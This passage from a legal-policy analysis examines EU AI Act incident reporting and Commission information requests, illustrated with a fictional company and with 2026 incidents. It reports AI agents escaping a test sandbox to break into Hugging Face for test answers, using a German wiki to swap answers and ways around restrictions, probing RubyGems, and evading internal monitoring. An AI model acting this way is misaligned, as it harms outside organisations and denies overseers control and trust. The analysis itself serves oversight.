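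The broader reading is more convincing. The drafters would have had little reason to name weight theft if it hardly ever counted as a serious incident, and a company that loses exclusive control of a model worth billions has arguably suffered serious harm to its property anyway. A company that has not signed the Code has more room to stay silent, because Article 55 requires it to protect its model against theft but does not expressly require it to report a theft.

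### The reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

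Larch, the invented company from the earlier example, can show how the reporting works. In late September 2027, criminals use its model to break into a paper mill's network and ruin two machines. On Wednesday 6 October, the mill's security firm sends Larch logs that show the model's involvement. The table lists the nine items of information and what Larch might write in its first report.

| Information required | Larch's first report |
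|---|---|
| Start and end dates | 27 to 29 September 2027 |
| Harm and victims | Two ruined machines at one paper mill |
| Chain of events | Criminals opened three accounts, used the model to find a flaw in the mill's remote-access software and took over the machines' controls |
| Model | The version released in June, with the web-browsing tool added in September |
| Material on the model's involvement | The security firm's logs and Larch's records of the three accounts |
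| The company's response | Closed the accounts and started an investigation |
| Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other users of the same remote-access software |
| Root cause analysis | Not yet available |
| Related patterns, including near misses | Not yet available |

Larch must submit its first report by Monday 11 October because a cyberattack caused the damage. If the machinery had been ruined without a cyberattack, Larch would have had 15 days. If the attack had also permanently disabled a power plant, the deadline would have been 8 October. Larch must cover the first seven items in the report and note any it does not yet know.

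The root cause analysis is likely to take longest. Larch has to describe the inputs and outputs that contributed to the attack and how the criminals got past its safeguards. It sends updates on 8 November and 6 December with whatever it has found. On 17 December it finishes a new safeguard and considers the incident resolved, so the final report is due by 15 February 2028. If the analysis is not ready sooner, the AI Office may not learn why the safeguards failed until almost 19 weeks after Larch became aware of the incident. Larch must keep the final report until at least February 2033.

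A company's lawyers may worry about putting all this in writing. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. Its doubt is reasonable, because the Commission's statement is not a promise of immunity. The AI Office could still conclude from Larch's account of how its safeguards failed that they had never been adequate.

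act legal also remarks that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A more important omission is in the Code's own list. None of the nine items is the date on which the company became aware of its model's involvement. That date starts the clock, so the AI Office may have to ask for it to find out whether a report was late.

### How this differs from Article 73

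People often confuse this duty with the separate one in Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, these providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, they report to the AI Office instead.

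The Commission probably added to the confusion by publishing the template for model providers while its draft guidance and template for Article 73 were still open for public comment. The European Commission (2025) states in the draft guidance that it does not cover the Article 55 duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* also points out. Latham & Watkins nevertheless suggests that companies subject to both duties use the guidance as a reference point. That makes sense for the shared definition of a serious incident, but not for procedure.

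Article 73 has the same limits of 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for most other harms. It has no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, but adds a two-day limit for widespread infringements, which are breaches of EU law that harm people across several member states. These limits run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, whereas the Code's run from when the model provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be much later. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft template for Article 73, also has fields for the date of awareness and the type of report.

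The rules differ more on what happens after a report. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 55 and Commitment 9 have no equivalent of either rule. Larch must investigate the attack and keep its records, but it could retrain the model before the AI Office could examine the version the criminals used.

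One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a patient dies after a high-risk triage tool built on Larch's model gives bad advice. The tool's maker would report to the national authority, and Larch would report to the AI Office. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the AI Office could learn of the death from them and notice if Larch had not reported it. This cross-check will take time to work because the AI Omnibus has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

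### Design choices from other industries

Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had incident reporting for a long time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine such industries to draw lessons for the United States. They identify seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. (They give Article 73 as the EU's mandate for general-purpose AI and do not mention Article 55 in that passage, which shows how easy the two are to mix up.)

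The EU requires reports only when someone or something has actually been harmed. Wei and Heim's broader working definition of an incident also includes near misses. Requiring actual harm keeps the number of reports manageable. Testers make models misbehave every day, often on purpose, and the AI Office could not usefully read about every case.

Still, the threshold is poorly suited to the disasters that Chapter V is supposed to prevent. These are rare or have never happened, so near misses are among the best evidence of how one might start. The AI Office would learn far more from a case where a model almost helped someone release a pathogen than from a routine breach of data protection law, but only the breach is reportable. Under the Code, incident reports include near misses only if they seem connected to an incident that did cause harm.

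A voluntary channel could fill some of this gap. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, each for a different group such as pilots, dispatchers or technicians. Article 55 does not prevent a provider from telling the AI Office about a near miss, but Commitment 9 sets up no separate channel for doing so.

Whether companies would use such a channel depends partly on the system's goal. A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, because people report less freely to a body that can punish them. The EU combines the two goals by giving the AI Office the root cause analysis, which is mostly useful for learning, and also letting it seek a fine against the company that wrote it. Mandatory reporting helps because staying silent about a serious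 incident is itself a breach. But the company decides whether it has good reason to suspect its model, and the prospect of a fine could affect that decision.

The duty under Article 55 also falls only on providers. Evidence from aviation suggests that reports from others help, though perhaps not much. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation authority, mostly through one central system. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. Outside reports may matter more for AI, because a model provider often cannot see what happens inside its customers' products.

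The Act covers incidents that harm safety or rights, and the Code adds security breaches. Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so the AI Office knows which company is reporting, but the public may never find out. The EU mostly left the AI Office to decide what happens after a report. If the method that defeated Larch's safeguards also worked on its competitors' models, Article 55 would not oblige the AI Office to warn those competitors.

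## Incidents of 2026 and whether they had to be reported

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems or used them in ways the owners had not agreed to. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a long task without a person directing each step. No deaths or injuries are known. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, so it is unclear whether the companies had to report any of these cases.

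| Incident | What happened | How it came to light | When the AI Office knew | Formal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents running on two OpenAI models broke in during an internal test | Hugging Face detected the breach and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI named its models as the cause on 21 July | Before it became public, according to a Commission official | Yes |
| Three outside organisations | An Anthropic model got into their systems during testing | Anthropic disclosed it | Before it became public, according to the same official | Unclear; Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily |
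| German-language wiki | OpenAI agents used the site as a message board for about two months in the spring | Outside researchers published their findings on 4 September | By 7 September | Probably, but news reports conflict |
| RubyGems | OpenAI agents used a software registry in May and, according to researchers, looked for a way to attack it | Outside security researchers published their findings on 11 September | By 18 September | No, as of 18 September |

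### Hugging Face and the three other organisations

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

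One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI had not released the other, which its August technical report described as an "internal-only research model" with "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes that passage because it raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models a company uses only in-house.

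OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but the timing is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. The origin of this news report is unclear, so it deserves some caution. The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with that of Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur, who complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. They could both be right if OpenAI told the AI Office privately and nobody told Parliament.

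Even exact dates for the report would not show whether OpenAI was on time. The Code's deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and accounts differ on how early OpenAI could have noticed the problem. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws on a talk that two OpenAI staff members gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. He writes that the agents had been sharing results with one another inside OpenAI's systems, that the monitoring meant to catch this missed it, and that an unrelated outage exposed it about two months later. However, a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), cites an investigation by security experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue.

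On either account, OpenAI probably did not have to report anything in May. The agents had not yet harmed anyone, as far as is known, and the definition excludes near misses. A duty to report near misses might have given the AI Office about two months' warning, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the communications as a near miss.

Anthropic's case is similar but less well documented. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, it also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily before it sent them formal requests. This does not establish whether Anthropic also filed an incident report under Article 55, since a company that believes it has no duty to report can still brief the regulator without accepting a duty to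 report the next incident.

Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September, in which a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Almost two months had passed by then, and Google told the public only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment (Fischer and Presta 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

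### The wiki: did OpenAI file a report?

The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026), an AFP story, reports that thousands of OpenAI agents posted some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers that was open to edits from anyone. The agents used the messages to exchange answers to test questions and ways around the restrictions on them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

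On 7 September journalists asked the Commission about the wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported that spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI sent a report on it. AFP quoted Regnier as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report." Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) called it a formal report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relied on Reuters, so it is not separate evidence.

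On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated the opposite, that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. The order of events cannot explain the contradiction, because the Commission would still have had any report it held on 7 September.

The earlier accounts are more convincing, so OpenAI probably filed a report on the wiki by 7 September. Two news agencies reported that Regnier had confirmed a filing, and one of them printed his words. A Commission spokesperson confirmed what Euractiv wrote about RubyGems, but Euractiv cited nobody for its sentence on the wiki and linked instead to its own earlier article about Regnier's warning of 7 September. Its reporter may have understood the "incident report" to be the one on Hugging Face, or may have meant that OpenAI did not report the wiki until it was public. These are guesses that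 only OpenAI or the Commission could confirm.

Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI sent it soon after its leadership learned of the incident, the company acted without outside pressure, whether or not it was required to report. If OpenAI sent it on 5 or 6 September, the AI Office could already have read about the incident in the news.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers publish and download code. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it had not been able to confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

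A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report. Such informal contact doesn't include the Code's sequence of a first report, regular updates and a final report with a root cause analysis.

### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act has three provisions that could take a model under test outside the reporting duty:

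- Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

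Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy (cep), a think tank, concludes from Article 2(8) that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty. He argues that the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market, whereas this model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities take place before release. The commentary on Huxiu reaches a similar conclusion from the definitions. Only a company that places a model on the market is its provider, so a model that never leaves the company would have no provider and carry no duties.

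Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view of Hugging Face and consider the incident reportable, although they warn that future incidents may not be.

The facts favour them. Küsters describes a single unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI tested it after its release. Article 2(8) covers only testing that takes place before a model is on the market. OpenAI could reply that customers never had the version it tested, which had its safety filters off, but that reply would be weak. The Act regulates the model, and the filters that block requests are separate from it. If switching them off created a new, unreleased model, any provider could escape its duties by removing a filter before a test.

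A better defence would be that the incident should be attributed only to the unreleased model, which is exempt, because it did all the damage while Sol's agents merely ran alongside it. But OpenAI itself attributed the incident to a combination of agents built on both models. The definition also covers incidents that an AI system leads to "indirectly", so Sol's agents would not have needed to carry out the final break-in themselves. The AI Office would still have to determine from OpenAI's records exactly what they contributed.

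### If only the unreleased model had been involved

Without Sol, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. The argument would start from the wording of Article 55(1)(c), which requires "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report relevant information about serious incidents but does not tie the incident to a particular model. OpenAI is such a provider because of the models it sells, so on a literal reading it could owe a report on any serious incident that one of its models causes, whether or not that model has been released.

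Other parts of the Act also cover the period before release. Providers may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while they are still training it, and the risks they must assess include those that come from the model's development. Recital 115 mentions incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. Recital 97 states more broadly that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

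But recital 97 goes on to exclude models used only for research, development and prototyping before release, so both sides can cite it. Recitals also cannot override Article 2(8), which is binding and makes no exception for systemic-risk models. A court would probably hesitate to read Article 55 so literally that the exemption meant nothing for companies that already sell a model.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address the problem by defining a model's lifecycle. It starts with the large pre-training run, which usually takes most of the data and computation, and includes any further development by the same provider, before or after release. The Commission expects providers to manage systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. This makes sense for risk assessment, which should begin before release.

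A company could also have a duty for an unreleased model if it made that model by further training one already on the market, even for internal use only. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, the guidelines would treat the internal version as part of the released model. If the internal version comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model and the exemption still applies. Whether OpenAI had a duty for its research model this way would depend on how the company built it.

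The guidelines leave a difficulty unresolved for models from a new pre-training run. One could read the Act as imposing duties only from the day of release, by which time a company must have done the required tests and risk assessments. That works well for tests but badly for incidents. Suppose Larch, the invented company from earlier, was still testing its model in April 2027 when the model wrecked another company's servers. Larch would have no duty to report in April. When it released the model on 1 June, it would either have to report "without undue delay" an incident that was already weeks old, or never have to report it. In either case, the AI Office would not get a warning when it was useful.

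Article 2(8) might not cover a model that the company never intends to release. It exempts activity "prior to" placing on the market, which suggests that a release will follow. Article 2(6) also might not apply, because it requires scientific research to be the model's only purpose, and a company that uses a research model to write code for its products has a commercial purpose too. Andrš argues that such models may fall under the Act. The Commission's view that some internal use counts as placing on the market supports this argument, though a one-off cyberattack test does not obviously count as such use.

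Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI's test seems unlikely to have become such testing when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The Act defines the term as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI did not intend its test to take place there.

For an incident that involves only an unreleased model, Küsters is probably right under the current text, unless the model shares its pre-training run with a released one or the company was also using it commercially. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report such incidents, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He cites aviation as a precedent, since independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Guidance would be the quickest option, but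 it could only interpret the exemption in Article 2(8). A binding duty for exempt models would require amending the Act.

### Whether the harm was serious enough

Even when a model has been released, an incident must be reported only if it is serious, and the case for reporting is weaker on this point than on testing. The Hugging Face break-in killed or injured nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt a power grid or anything comparable. Access to personal data might have made it a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

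The remaining question is whether the intrusion caused serious harm to property. Hugging Face presumably had to pay staff to clean up after it, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. The Act sets no minimum loss for harm to count as serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in the definition undefined or vague, which has drawn criticism from industry.

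For these reasons, Fischer and Presta write that the definition arguably would not cover the break-in. They cite Bastians and Herbosch for this, although those two lawyers conclude that the incident was reportable. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but these are not binding.

The Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches supports the same conclusion, since it fits a break-in by a company's own model at least as well as it fits the theft of a model. OpenAI could still rely on the strict reading of the Act's definition. But as a signatory, it would then be asking the AI Office to trust its compliance with the Code while disputing one of the Code's deadlines.

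OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The duty applies only if GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the break-in and a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident even without much damage, and both points are uncertain.

By the same reasoning, the case for a duty to report the other incidents is weaker. Anthropic's duty would depend on whether the model was on the market and what it did once inside the three organisations. At RubyGems, even the researchers described only attempts, and a failed attempt is a near miss. The wiki's owners lost control of a dormant site for a while, which is hard to call serious harm to property. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki fits neither the Code's deadline for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. Yet it is surely more useful for a supervisor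 to know about two months of misbehaviour by thousands of agents than about many incidents that clearly qualify.

American state laws have a similar weakness. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires the model to use deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face break-in may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it clearly meets all of them. Agents that steal test answers might be deceiving the developer, or they might just be using every available means to finish the task.

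Their main objection is that reporting laws should produce the information needed to judge an incident, but a law that requires a report only after someone has established deception or catastrophic risk requires that judgment first. The EU's rules have less of this problem because under the Code, a reasonable suspicion about the model's role is enough to require a first report. But the company still has to decide early whether the harm is serious, when it may know little about what its agents did.

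### Who decides that an incident is serious

In practice, the provider makes the first decision. The AI Office can disagree later, but only about incidents it has heard of.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read the reporting duty rather narrowly, because the Hugging Face incident appears to be OpenAI's most serious known incident. That inference depends on Euractiv's claim that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. If OpenAI did report it, as seems likely, it reported an incident with no proven damage but not the RubyGems incident, in which researchers alleged an attempted attack. No simple harm threshold explains that choice. OpenAI might have judged the scale of the wiki incident more important, or it might not have believed the researchers' account of RubyGems.

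OpenAI's public statements support the second explanation to some extent. If the agents at RubyGems only did harmless tasks and read public information, as OpenAI says, there was no serious incident to report. But OpenAI based this on its own investigation. The researchers who disagreed could see what reached RubyGems, but presumably not OpenAI's internal records of the agents' instructions and reasoning. The AI Office would need those records to decide which account was right, and without a formal report it has to ask for them.

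OpenAI gave a different explanation for the wiki. It called the incident misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developers did not intend, and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing information about such behaviour. It promised its own disclosure framework within weeks and published one on 16 September. The explanation has some merit, because the Act has no category for misalignment and the Code sets no deadline for reporting it unless someone suffers one of the listed harms. But a lack of standards is a better explanation for uncertainty about a duty to report than for weeks of silence, since nothing in the Act stopped OpenAI from telling the AI Office as soon as its leadership knew.

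OpenAI has been more openly self-critical about an incident outside the EU. One of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Companies may understandably want a complete account before they report, so the Code allows a first report to say that details are not yet known. But a company that has not yet decided whether an incident is serious can delay even that first report.

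The Commission's warning on 7 September was mainly about the quality of reports. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," Regnier said, and he told companies to be precise about the measures they planned to take. He also said that the Commission had seen many losses of control recently and took them extremely seriously, but he did not say whether companies must report a loss of control that causes no damage. Eleven days later, the AI Office still had no formal report on RubyGems.

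Outsiders brought several of the incidents to light. Hugging Face detected its own breach, and independent researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. These discoveries depended on traces that outsiders could see, such as thousands of messages on a public website. If an agent entered a system and left few traces, its developer might be the only one able to detect it, or nobody might. TNW makes a related point about the wiki incident, which is that a regime fails if it relies on the provider to notice a problem first and the provider misses it.

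The AI Office has tried to narrow this gap by asking companies about incidents. In November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The incident reports it had received were evidently not enough for it to count the incidents itself.

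## Formal requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider, which can be fined for ignoring the demand or answering incorrectly. The AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, and used it again in the autumn to question OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require it to draw up, such as records of adversarial testing. The Commission can also ask for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. This could include explanations that nobody has written down yet, such as why the provider stopped a test when it did.

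Signatories of the Code already send the AI Office much of this material. OpenAI and Google, for example, have agreed to file test results routinely. A formal request is the Office's surest way to get similar results from a company that has not signed, like Meta.

Article 91 applies only to the provider of the model. It does not let the Commission demand logs from a company that an AI agent has hacked, from a cloud supplier or from an outside evaluator, though any of them could hand over material voluntarily. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit that it broke the law. The same limit would presumably apply to requests under Article 91.

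Before it sends a request, the AI Office may, but does not have to, start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The article does not explain what this involves. The AI Office could use it to find out what records exist, because the request must specify the information required, and an official who does not know how a company stores its test logs could easily ask for the wrong ones. But a dialogue also warns the company about the coming request.

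The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The stated purpose gives the company some protection, because the company can object to questions unrelated to it.

The Act does not set a standard deadline for replying to a request. The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), require it to consider all the relevant facts and interests when it sets one. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. The time limit starts on the next working day after the company receives the request, which is normally Monday if the request arrives on a Friday. A file that the Commission cannot open does not count as a reply, but the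 company gets a chance to fix the problem.

The provider or its representative must answer the request. Providers based outside the EU normally need an authorised representative inside it, so the AI Office has a contact there. Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or gives incorrect information. This is separate from any fine for unsafe practices. If Larch, the invented company from earlier, had excellent security but carelessly told the AI Office that it had tested a safeguard when it had not, the Commission could fine it for that answer alone. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's main rules.

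That specific liability does not cover what companies file under the Code or say in informal talks, because those are not answers to a formal request. The AI Office therefore has good reason to request information formally even when a company has already provided it.

### What "simple request" means

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, warns that the request was less simple than the title suggests.

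The term comes from EU competition law, which lets the Commission ask for information through a simple request or a formal decision. A company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, although it can be punished for a false answer. A formal decision requires the company to answer, and the Commission can fine it for not doing so. The company can challenge the decision in court. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same two forms.

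The AI Act has only one form of information request. Article 91 does not mention a formal decision, and the European Commission's procedural rules do not add one for information requests, though they do for access to the model itself. As Article 101 is worded, a company can be fined for ignoring a request made without a formal decision.

In practice, the Commission seems likely to ask twice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that the Commission can send a new request to a company that does not respond, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not require a second request, but sending one makes sense. Each request must warn companies about fines for wrong answers but not about fines for silence, so a company that ignored the first could complain that nobody had told it the consequences.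 The Commission must also show intention or negligence, and a company would struggle to explain why it missed two requests.

### From a filing to a question

The AI Office will often base its questions on information a company has already sent. The table shows some questions it could ask Larch about the attack on the paper mill, in which the criminals used three accounts.

| What Larch filed | What is missing | What the AI Office could ask for |
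|---|---|---|
| Model Report, June 2027 | Most of the runs behind the cyberattack test results | Full logs of those tests |
| Update on the web-browsing tool, September 2027 | Any test of a user spreading an attack over several accounts | The test plan and the reasons for leaving this out |
| First incident report, October 2027 | The date on which Larch learned of its model's involvement | Its correspondence with the mill's security firm |
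| Final incident report, February 2028 | Whether anyone else had used the same method | The results of a search of its usage records since June |

The AI Office might not start with a formal request, because Larch signed the Code, which commits it to supply more test samples and certain internal records on request. A phone call might be enough to get the missing date. A formal request under Article 91 becomes useful if Larch delays, or if the answer matters so much that the AI Office wants to back the request with the threat of a fine.

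Suppose Larch then replies that it searched its records and found no other cases, but doesn't describe the search. The AI Office could ask again. It could also evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the AI Act, which allows evaluations to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Office can evaluate compliance only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, so a vague answer can give it grounds to demand access to the model.

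The European Commission's procedural rules let it take these steps before it opens formal proceedings. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, although the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission is therefore unlikely to run out of time if an incident comes to light late or a company takes months to answer.

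A larger problem is that the company writes the answer. If Larch's monitoring missed three similar attacks, an honest reply would leave them out, and the Commission could fine Larch for the incomplete answer only if it showed that Larch had been negligent. In a November 2026 open letter to the European Council, summarised by Uuk, a group including three civil society organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell similarly argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The group wants the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results, and the Commission to follow its requests with stronger powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

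### Complaints, whistleblowers and experts

Information from outsiders can also lead to a request, and is especially useful when a company has missed an incident or not reported it. Mätzler lists three channels that the AI Office has set up: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (businesses that build products on someone else's model).

Article 89 of the Act gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the rules. They must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the provider breached them. For example, Article 53 requires model providers to tell downstream firms about a model's capabilities and limits, so a company that sells hospital software built on Larch's model could complain if Larch had not told it about a serious limitation. If the complaint led the Commission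 to open proceedings, the software company would have a right to give its views before the Commission closed them without a fine.

These businesses see how a model behaves in real products, so their complaints could be very informative. But their own products depend on the model's provider, so they may not want to upset it. A firm that can easily switch to another model might prefer to switch rather than complain.

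Whistleblowers can know things that customers can't, such as whether managers overruled the safety team before a release. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Member states apply the directive through their national laws, so it probably protects an engineer in Dublin much better than one in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

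The AI Office also has to be careful about how it uses a tip, because it must specify the information it requests. If it asked Larch for the minutes of one meeting, Larch might work out who gave the tip. Requesting the minutes of every release meeting that year would better protect the source, but the AI Office would have more to read.

Members of the public have a right to complain under Article 85, but those complaints go to national authorities, which do not supervise the models. The complaint tool lets people complain directly to the AI Office. It could suit independent security researchers like those who exposed the RubyGems incident. They had evidence about OpenAI's agents but were not its employees or, as far as is known, its business customers.

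The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a rapporteur makes the request with the authorisation of at least a third of the members, which is 20 experts on a panel of 60. The Commission may then send the request but does not have to.

### The August round

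The Commission sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. Its procedural rules had entered into force two weeks before the requests, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed the requests in an interview with Euractiv on 26 August. She said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions on safety, but did not name them.

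A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv reported that the Commission had sent parallel requests on copyright to more than 30 companies. Only a handful of companies have systemic-risk models, so most of the recipients probably did not receive the safety questions.

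In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). By then the Commission may already have sent OpenAI and Anthropic their second set of questions, so her statement does not prove that either company received a letter in August.

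Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because it had been in "very close dialogue" with some of them in recent months. A company that talked openly to the AI Office could therefore avoid a formal request. This seems a reasonable use of a small staff's time, but a company that talks a lot may still leave something out, and without a formal request it doesn't face a fine under Article 91 for doing so.

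Virkkunen described four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question clearly relates to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed five weeks before the letters went out.

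The questions on outside evaluators may be the most useful, because a company's filings don't reliably show how independent its evaluations were. A company can attach a favourable outside report to its Model Report even if the evaluators had only a few days with the model, or were given a version with safeguards on after asking for one without them. By comparing answers from several companies, the AI Office can see which give evaluators unusually little access. The questions on monitoring could also help it judge incident reports. If a company has reported no incidents, the first thing to check is whether its monitoring would have detected them.

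Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. The subjects Virkkunen described fit the duties in that article, so they probably come from these questions. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or systemic-risk models, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. He writes that the Office's approach had been very cooperative before August.

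### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

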